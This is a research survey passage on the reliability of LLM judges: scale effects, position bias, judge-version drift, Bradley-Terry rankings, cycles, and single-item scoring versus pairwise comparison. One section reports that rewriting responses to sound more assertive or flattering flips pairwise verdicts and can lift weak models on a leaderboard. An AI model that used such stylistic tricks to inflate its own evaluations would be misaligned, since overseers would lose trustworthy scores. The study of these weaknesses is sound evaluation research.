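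*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) compares a rubric to a multiple-choice question. The judge sees only one response but still chooses from a list of scores, and it may be biased toward certain positions in that list. Running the prompt with the rubric's scores in a few random orders reduced the resulting error for most models.

The numbers at the ends of the scale also affect the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 scales, then converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale.

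The worst results came from unusual scales. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because of a bias towards round numbers near the top. That score converts to 80 out of 100, whereas the judge's usual score on the 0–5 scale, a 5, converts to 100. When the prompt said that a fully correct or excellent response should get the maximum, the share of maths answers whose scores moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. This instruction helped much less on open-ended prompts, where the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%.

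The choice between ordinary scales had smaller effects. Changing from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 4.8% of maths scores and 20.0% of instruction-following scores by more than 10 points. Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale.

### Separating the item from the prompt

An exam result depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the questions. *Item response theory* estimates the two separately, and Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges. In their model, each item has a hidden quality, θ, and the probability that it gets a score of at least k is

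P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β(k)))).

The threshold β(k) is the quality at which an item has an even chance of scoring k or more. The value α measures how sharply scores respond to quality. Suppose an item has a quality of 1, α is 2, and the thresholds for a 4 and a 5 are 0.5 and 1.5. The item will get at least a 4 with probability 0.73 and a 5 with probability 0.27, so it will get exactly a 4 with probability 0.46.

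Choi and colleagues ran each prompt in its original form and with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but an item's quality stays the same across versions. They then calculated two measures:

- *Prompt consistency* is based on how much quality varies among items with the same score. The researchers compared this variance across the four versions and accepted a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10.
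- *Marginal reliability* is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences between items, not uncertainty in the estimates. The minimum was 0.70.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o, for example, met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but not for coherence, where its coefficient of variation was 0.29. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to small edits. For the naturalness of dialogue, changing from a 3-point to a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but a 7-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

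### Drift between judge versions

Scoring each item in a fresh call prevents drift within a conversation, but scores can still shift if a provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges and found that essay scores shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a school switched judges between two year groups, the second group's writing could seem much worse or better than the first's even if its quality were the same.

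It might seem natural to assume that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with three upgrades of open-weight models, which scored the same machine-learning research proposals before and after, and found no such rule. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- *The whole scale moves.* Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. If the items keep their order, recalibration can convert old scores into new ones.
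- *Items change order.* Two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores, so no conversion will work and the old items need rescoring.
- *The judge stops distinguishing between items.* Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, which left 86% of pairs tied. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a judge for the task.

The last failure would be easy to miss, because Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments about each proposal. Real upgrades can also combine these changes. Even with Qwen, which mainly shifted the whole scale, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before relying on it.

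### Has the judge changed, or the system?

Suppose a company uses a judge to monitor its chatbot, and the average score falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The chatbot may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with a frozen set of items that humans have already scored. The current judge regularly rescores items from this set, and its scores are compared with the human ones over time. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these items, so if the judge's average on them also falls by 0.10, the judge has become stricter. If the average stays the same, the judge probably hasn't changed.

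Li measured two real changes on a scale from 0 to 1. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other kept the model but added instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

| Items | Quality scored | New model | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant responses | Helpfulness | +0.064 | −0.152 |
| | Correctness | −0.008 | −0.120 |
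| | Coherence | +0.022 | −0.092 |
| | Complexity | +0.050 | −0.043 |
| | Verbosity | +0.072 | +0.025 |
| Summaries | Overall | +0.048 | −0.230 |
| | Accuracy | +0.031 | −0.097 |
| | Coverage | +0.071 | −0.193 |
| | Coherence | +0.037 | −0.134 |

The new model was slightly more lenient on almost everything, while the stricter prompt had larger effects that varied between qualities. A single correction for all scores would therefore be wrong for most of them.

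In the main set-up, the judge rescores one of 200 frozen items for every five new ones. The statistical test can be repeated after every score without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. When nothing had changed, an ordinary significance test repeated after every score gave false alarms in 75% of simulated runs on assistant responses.

A stricter judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, so the alarm for the chatbot may go off before the alarm for the judge. Li's method therefore waits for up to 300 more items before attributing the drop to the chatbot, in case the frozen set shows that the judge has changed. With this delay, it correctly identified the stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in every run on summaries.

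The smaller shift from the new model was harder to detect. With 200 frozen items, the method detected it in all 60 runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries, but with 50 frozen items, rescored a quarter as often, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Even with 200, detection typically took about 500 new items, so many labels would already be on the new scale.

The frozen items also need to resemble those the judge normally scores. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the fixed set but only 0.11 stricter on a wider sample, where the difference could have been due to chance. If the judge and the chatbot change at about the same time, Li's method identifies the judge as the cause, so someone still has to check the chatbot.

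With the stricter prompt, only 26% of summaries kept the same overall score, although the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.84. Adding 0.23 to every new score would restore the old average, but many individual summaries would still have a different score.

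## Comparing two items

To compare two responses about coffee on a wool jumper, an experimenter puts the question and both responses in one prompt and asks the judge to name the better one or call a tie. Suppose the short method (A) comes first, the detailed method (B) comes second, and the judge picks B. The experimenter then runs the prompt again with the responses swapped. If the judge picks B again, the experimenter accepts that verdict. If it picks A, it has chosen the second response both times, and the verdicts contradict each other.

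One common rule for such cases keeps a winner only if both orders agree. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, points out that this rule filters out unstable pairs without resolving them, so some pairs get no label. A looser version also accepts a winner if the other order gives a tie. Another rule counts a reversal as a tie. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) does this when ranking search results, but warns that the tied passages aren't always equally relevant.

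If the judge can say how much better a response is, the experimenter can separate preference from position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) turns each verdict into a number, from +2 if the first response is much better to −2 if the second one is. When the responses swap places, the judge's preference q changes sign but its position bias b doesn't:

first verdict = q + b, second verdict = −q + b.

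Half the difference between the verdicts is therefore q, and half their sum is b. If the judge gives +2 when B comes first and 0 when B comes second, q and b are both 1. The judge slightly prefers B and also favours the first position by one step. This calculation assumes that all steps are equal, and it can be wrong at the ends of the scale, where a verdict cannot go any higher or lower.

### From verdicts to a scale

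The usual way to turn many pairwise verdicts into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It resembles Thurstone's law but uses a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. Each item i has a score a_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i − a_j))).

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between two scores as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. A win rate of 75% gives a gap of ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10.

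Gaps between scores add up. If B beats A 75% of the time and A beats the response that only asks about the jumper's colour (D) 75% of the time, then B is 2.20 above D, and the model predicts that B will beat D 90% of the time. Real win rates are seldom this consistent, and four responses have six win rates but only three independent gaps. A program therefore computes the scores that make the whole set of verdicts most probable. On a leaderboard, the items are language models, and each verdict compares two models' responses to one prompt.

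The model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of its predictions. As with Thurstone's method, the scale has no absolute zero, so researchers have to choose a zero point. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) sets one model's score to 0, while *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) mentions making all the scores add up to 0 as another option. Either way, a score of 1.10 can mean that a response beats the reference response 75% of the time, but it doesn't show whether the response is good.

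Scores are also comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects the items. If nobody compares responses about the jumper with responses about tax returns, the two groups have separate scales, and the gap between their scores is arbitrary.

### Position bias

Teams led by Lianmin Zheng in 2023 and Peiyi Wang in 2024 were among the first to show that swapping the order of two responses can change an LLM judge's verdict. More recent measurements of this effect range from almost no change to a reversal of most verdicts.

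Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human preferences. They showed the pairs in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Yet Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so running the same prompt again would not have revealed its bias.

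Order can affect verdicts even when the win rate is 50%. If a judge always picks the first response in 10% of pairs and always picks the second in another 10%, the biases cancel out in the win rate, but swapping the responses still flips the verdict in 20% of pairs. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured the flip rate for 16 of the judges. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% to 38%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder questions. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these results may not hold for those models in normal use.

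Some of the flips would have happened without a swap, because judges also vary from run to run. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap and 3% change when the same prompt runs twice, the *excess* is 9 points. On 439 pairs of responses, mostly to ordinary user questions, five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts after a swap. Eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, all did. Some of the typed models were built on Qwen3.8-27B, also one of the five LLM judges, so the bias doesn't seem to come from the underlying model alone. The LLM judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may have reduced the bias.

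Position bias persists in harder or more subjective comparisons. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* reports that one judge of edited images, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, compared with 10.5% when the same prompt was rerun. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertisements, and their verdicts did not match after a swap 31.4% of the time on average. Even the best judge had an error rate of 24.4%.

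The direction of the position bias can depend on the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When swapping the order of a pair changed its verdict, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the school texts but only 3% for the essays, so a correction based on one task would have made the bias worse on the other.

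Telling the judge to ignore the order of the responses doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey tested eight models, mostly from 2025, and found that they chose the second response about 61% of the time. With one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias increased this preference by more than 5 percentage points.

### What averaging removes

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add position bias to the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, the log-odds that i beats j, which would normally equal a_i − a_j, are

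- a_i − a_j + b if i comes first, and
- a_i − a_j − b if i comes second.

Suppose B's true advantage over A is 1.10 in log-odds, which should give a 75% win rate, and the judge has a strong bias of 2 towards the first position. B will win 96% of the time when it comes first and 29% of the time when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives (3.10 − 0.90) / 2 = 1.10, so the bias cancels out. Averaging the win rates instead gives 62%, which still puts B ahead but implies an advantage of only 0.50, less than half the true value. Averaged win rates also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Cai and colleagues estimate the bias and the scores together.

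*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also recommends adding a term for position. This can reduce the number of calls, because estimating the bias often doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. But a single b per judge assumes that the bias is the same for every pair. This is not always true, since GPT-5.4-mini has opposite preferences on school texts and essays.

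A judge that returns only a winner gives the experimenter much less to average. If each response wins once when the order is swapped, the result is a tie, whether the two are equally good or the judge's position bias has hidden a real difference. Averaging over both orders also can't remove a preference that doesn't depend on position, such as one for longer responses. Cai and colleagues note that LLM judges can still differ systematically from people after the position effect is gone.

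### Cycles

A *cycle* occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to D and D to A. Each verdict can seem reasonable on its own. The judge might choose A over B because it is shorter, B over D because it is more complete, and D over A because it asks about the jumper's colour before recommending anything.

Sorting algorithms infer some of the results, so when there is a cycle, the final ranking depends on which pairs they compare. An algorithm that starts with A against B and B against D will put D last, while one that starts with B against D and D against A will put A last. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one verdict. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score if each wins once and loses once, so the scores alone don't reveal the cycle. *BlitzRank* (2026) explicitly places items that form a cycle in the same tier.

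Rankings based on a single reference model have a similar problem. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 language models by their win rates against one of them, then repeated this with each of the others as the reference. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave a ranking closer to one based on human votes. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is now old, but ranking against a single reference would have the same weakness with any judge whose preferences are inconsistent.

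Unlike single-item scores, pairwise verdicts can form cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to D, and D to A. Wang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before a pairwise verdict made judges more accurate but made their preferences less consistent in this sense.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured both order effects and contradictions between pairs. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders, which gave 30 verdicts per question. They then calculated two measures:

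- *Intra-pair instability* (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the two orders give conflicting verdicts.
- *Weak total order violation* (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy version of the test, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were much closer in quality. The table shows the best and worst of the 13 general-purpose judges on the hard version, along with GPT-5-Chat and human annotators.

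| Grader | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

The human annotators were 20 graduate students who judged a sample of 50 questions from each version. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their results include disagreement between people as well as order effects. The LLM judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of their instability is random variation.

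TOV mostly reflects conflicts within pairs rather than cycles. When the two orders of a pair conflict, at least one of the two verdicts has to change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, this accounts for 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question, and contradictions between different pairs add only about 0.3.

Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair, which reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Combining three different judges' verdicts also helped a little, but having copies of one model debate the answers usually made the verdicts less consistent.

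### How many votes a verdict needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measures how often a judge's verdict changes when it compares the same two responses again. The study used 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. For each task, GPT-4o-mini wrote one response and GPT-4o wrote the other, and the pairs were deliberately close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order, at a temperature of 1. They also scored each response on its own 50 times, from 1 to 10.

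The study defines a pair's flip rate as the share of trials whose verdict differs from the most common one. The mean was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of tasks had a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where the most common verdict, a tie, accounted for only 44% of trials.

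The study drew smaller random samples from the 50 trials to estimate how many votes it takes to recover the majority verdict of all 50. A single vote matched that verdict 86.6% of the time. On average, it took about 3 votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. The 15 less stable tasks needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, which more votes with the same wording would not have revealed.

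Because the order was random, the flip rate combines position bias with randomness in the judge's choices. A judge that always picked the first response would have a flip rate of about 50% from position bias alone. Running each order separately would have distinguished the two. The study also reports that response A won the majority in 72% of tasks when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and interprets this as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote every response A, so it may have preferred its own writing, as the study acknowledges.

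The judges often picked a winner even when their single-item scores barely differed. The average gap between the two responses' mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt allowed ties, but a tie was the most common verdict in only 3 of 29 tasks for GPT-4.1-mini and in none for GPT-4o-mini. *The Coin Flip Judge?* concludes that pairwise verdicts can exaggerate small or non-existent differences. This explains the unstable verdicts well, but it is less convincing for the many pairs where a judge chose the same winner all 50 times. Both sets of responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, and scores so close to the maximum may have hidden a difference that was visible side by side.

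### Do close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that studies like these make judges look worse than they are, because inconsistency is concentrated in pairs whose items are similar in quality, and mistakes on those pairs have little effect on a ranking.

The argument follows from the Bradley-Terry model. If two items' scores are 0.1 apart, the better one should win 52.5% of the time, so a loss is almost as likely as a win and is weak evidence of a fault in the judge. If the scores are 3 apart, the better one should win 95.3% of the time, and a loss is about 20 times less likely than a win. A judge that often gets such a pair wrong probably has a fault, but an overall flip rate counts both pairs equally.

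To test this, Brocai and Becker had six small and mid-sized judges compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays that people had already rated. Gemma 3 12B gave the same verdict in both orders for 57% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. The smaller Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of all school-text pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their rankings had similar correlations with the human ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation for consistency on all pairs was 0.56, which could have been due to chance.

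They found almost no strict cycles, at least when they counted conflicting verdicts as ties. In most violations, a judge tied A with B and B with D but preferred A to D. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

The argument works well for ranking systems that differ clearly in quality. Each system takes part in many comparisons, so random errors on close pairs tend to cancel out, and swapping two neighbours barely changes the ranking. The argument is weaker for a leaderboard of the best models, which may be meant to show which of two similar systems is better. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more there. Their evidence comes only from educational texts, not chatbot responses.

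The argument fails when each pair becomes a training label. A preference dataset often has just two responses per prompt, so there are no other comparisons to correct a bad verdict. The responses also tend to be close in quality if one model wrote both, as in the hard version of Feng and colleagues' test. There, even the best judge gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of pairs, so about a quarter of its labels would depend on the order or on chance if it saw each pair once. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of training a model on preference pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) explains that standard DPO treats every label as correct, so a near-tie counts as a definite preference and a wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction.

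Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. Brocai and Becker describe a judge that is accurate on distant pairs but picks the longer text when a pair is close, which they consider much better than a judge with the opposite strengths. They are right about ranking, but a model trained on thousands of close pairs labelled by this judge would learn to write longer responses.

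## Where single-item scores and pairwise verdicts disagree

Suppose a judge separately scores two methods for getting coffee out of wool, giving the short one (A) an 8 and the detailed one (B) a 7, but picks B when it compares them directly. This disagreement between a judge's scores and its pairwise verdict on the same responses is called *score-comparison inconsistency*.

People also reverse their preferences this way, as they did with Hsee's music dictionaries. A reversal isn't always a mistake. To find out which label is better, we need a reference label or a controlled change to one of the responses.

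### How often the two protocols conflict

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, looked for conflicts in about 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user queries. Each judge scored the responses from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different verdicts, the pair counted as a tie. The *conflict ratio* is the share of pairs with any of these problems:

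- The scores favour one response and the comparison favours the other.
- The scores tie, but the comparison has a winner.
- The scores differ, but the comparison is a tie.

Only a reversed preference is a real contradiction between the scores and the pairwise verdict. With five possible scores, many pairs will tie, and the conflict ratio counts ties as well as reversals, so a ratio of 23% doesn't mean that the judge reversed its preference in 23% of pairs.

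The method, also called TrustJudge, makes two corrections using the judge's probabilities for the possible answers. For the first, the judge scores on a 100-point scale, and the method calculates the expected score and converts it back to the original scale.

The second correction changes how the two orders of a pair combine. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| Verdict | A shown first | B shown first | Sum |
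|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B is better | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Tie | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The most likely verdict is A in one order and B in the other, which would normally count as a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders and picks B. Another version keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

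The next table shows the conflict ratio with and without the first correction. It also shows how the second correction changes the share of four-response sets whose pairwise verdicts are inconsistent, either forming a cycle or containing ties that contradict each other.

| Judge | Conflict ratio | With correction | Inconsistent sets | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
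| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

The first correction reduces conflicts partly because expected scores rarely tie. For Llama 3.1 70B, using expected scores on the original five-point scale alone lowered the conflict ratio to 17.1%.

Accuracy improved much less than agreement between the two protocols did. On the five-point scale, the corrected score was closer to the human-checked score than the ordinary score was in only 45–57% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise accuracy rose by 1 to 7 percentage points.

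Some judges had far more conflicts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained for reasoning, had a conflict ratio of 58.8%, about twice that of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that its training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Conflicts still occurred when the questions were narrower. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, and its average conflict ratio was 52.2%.

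### The case for scoring alone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that comparing responses makes a judge give too much weight to style. They use the term *distractor* for a feature the judge should ignore, such as a confident tone.

Their first experiment used MT-Bench and four open-weight judges, the 3B and 70B versions of Llama and the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. After a judge had chosen between two responses, another model rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any mistakes. In one example, an answer to a maths problem became "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

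The rewritten response then won about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9–10% when the preferences came from single-item scores on a 1–7 scale. The judge's size made no consistent difference.

All three kinds of rewrite flipped almost the same share of pairwise preferences, between 34.9% and 35.5%. This is a little suspicious, because assertiveness and flattery are different. Some pairs may have been so close that any rewrite would have changed the verdict, or the rewriting model may have improved the prose in general. The experiment didn't include a neutral paraphrase, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

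The second experiment had a clearer right answer. Each of 400 prompts contained a question and three format instructions, such as a number of paragraphs or a keyword to include, and a program checked whether the responses followed them. The judges had to assess only the format, so a response and its restyled version deserved a tie if both followed every instruction. Single-item scores tied in 85–93% of cases. Pairwise comparisons tied in only 2–7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

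Tripathi and colleagues then compared a response that followed all three instructions with a worse one that broke one, two or three of them, and made the worse response more assertive. The two large judges' pairwise verdicts became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of single-item scores hardly changed.

A developer could exploit this weakness to climb a leaderboard. To test this, the researchers ranked the six models in MT-Bench by Elo rating, which, like the Bradley-Terry model, turns wins and losses into scores. They then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably when the wins and losses came from pairwise verdicts, but the changes were smaller when they came from single-item scores.

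The ranking from single-item scores was more stable, but it doesn't seem to have been more accurate. It placed GPT-4 among the bottom three models, even though GPT-4 was much stronger than most of the others.

Scoring each response in a separate call also avoids cycles and keeps other responses from influencing its score. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses to varied prompts, Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B preferred response A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, compared with 7.6% for Llama 3 70B.

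To measure the influence of a third response, they had the same judges rank A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions both times. Under the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, replacing C with D should not change the order of A and B, but it reversed that order in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. These rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5% when the third response came first in the prompt. The results apply to listwise ranking, since a pairwise prompt has no third response.

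### The case for comparing

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examines *best-of-n selection*, a task in which small differences matter. A system generates several responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the one to use. In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores stored in the dataset.

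GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. They were more useful for identifying which prompts had produced good responses than for choosing between responses. When the scores were used to choose, GPT-5's *recovery* was 21%, where 0% is no better than picking at random and 100% is as good as always picking the best response. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and 67% of pairs tied.

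Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly and set the results beside its single-item scores for the same pairs:

| Protocol | Ties | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties as half right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item scoring | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Pairwise comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

When the two responses got different single-item scores, the resulting ranking was correct nearly as often as the pairwise verdicts were. The main weakness of single-item scoring was that it usually gave both responses the same score.

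GPT-5 gave both items the same single-item score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When prompted to compare the items directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with scores far apart. The pairwise verdicts therefore captured many differences that the single-item scores missed.

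The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones, in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. The easy pairs raise the overall accuracies, but not by enough to explain the result. If both protocols got all 500 right, removing them would leave accuracies of about 79% for comparison and 57% for scoring, counting ties as half right.

Even if pairwise comparison works better on single pairs, it may not lead to a better choice from a larger set. In a small test with four responses per prompt, comparing all six pairs led to worse choices than scoring each response once. Recovery fell from 26.2% with single-item scoring to 12.3% with pairwise comparison for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Pairwise comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. Single-item scoring with GPT-5 worked much better here than in the main experiment, so the 40 prompts may not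 be typical.

### Few flips can mean two things

These two sets of results are compatible. A coarse scale hides small differences whether or not they matter.

Suppose a judge's impressions of A and B correspond to 7.1 and 7.4, and it rounds both to 7. Rewriting A in a more assertive tone raises the judge's impression of it to 7.45, which still rounds to 7. This is the correct result, because only the tone changed. But A's score would also stay at 7 if improving A by adding a missing step raised the impression by the same amount. In a pairwise comparison, either change would make A win.

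A low flip rate can mean either that distractors have little effect on the judge or that the judge rarely distinguishes between responses. In the MT-Bench experiment, a flip occurred only if the rewritten response won, so a judge that gave every response a 5 would have had a flip rate of zero.

The way Tripathi and colleagues count ties makes this harder to resolve. They define a tie as identical scores and report ties in 85–93% of cases, but they use expected scores, which would almost never be identical for two responses. They presumably rounded the scores, but they don't give a rule for it. Rounding to whole numbers would have hidden small effects of style, and unrounded scores might have produced more flips.

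A judge's measured agreement can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In Girrbach and colleagues' five-point test, Llama 3 70B's agreement with GPT-4 would rise from 50% to 93% if ties counted as successes.

The format experiment is better evidence that single-item scores can be robust. The large judges still gave a lower score to a response that broke an instruction, even when it was more assertive, so their scores did vary with the responses. But a judge can easily spot a missing keyword without seeing another response. It is less clear that the judges would give a slightly better explanation a higher score.

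More precise scores can break ties without improving accuracy much. On 500 prompts, Landesberg averaged five scores for each response instead of using one. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. GPT-5 seems to use at least some information in comparisons that isn't available when it scores a single response, even repeatedly.

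A fair test needs to measure both kinds of sensitivity. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) sets out such a test for pairwise judges, using responses with citations or other apparent signs of evidence. The first measure subtracts the plain response's share of wins from the cited response's share. The second uses pairs in which the plain response is moderately better, and subtracts the cited response's share of wins from the plain response's share. A judge that calls every pair a tie gets 0 on both measures, which is ideal on the first but on the second means that the judge never picked the better response.

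### Tests with newer judges

The experiments with distractors used open-weight models from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because these had written or rewritten many of the responses, had a strong position bias and didn't provide the necessary probabilities. The results may therefore not apply to the strongest judges of 2026.

Pairwise comparison does well with newer judges when style is held constant. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, can recognise when a chatbot uses a customer's history correctly. For example, if a customer first asks for online appointments and later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones, a response that insists on online appointments is wrong. Each of the 403 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect response, matched for style, completeness and general factual accuracy.

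The correct response got the higher single-item score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9%, and the lower score in about 1%. Pairwise verdicts were 89.0% accurate. If ties count as half right, single-item scoring is 81% accurate, 8 points below pairwise. An experimenter who can set tied pairs aside might prefer single-item scores, because they were right in about 98% of the pairs that weren't tied.

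*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a test in which two versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash judged text descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. The judges scored each description from 0 to 10, compared pairs and ranked whole groups. The table shows how often the results matched the simulator's rewards, counting ties as half right.

| Judge | Scoring | Pairwise comparison | Ranking | Ties in scores |
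|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

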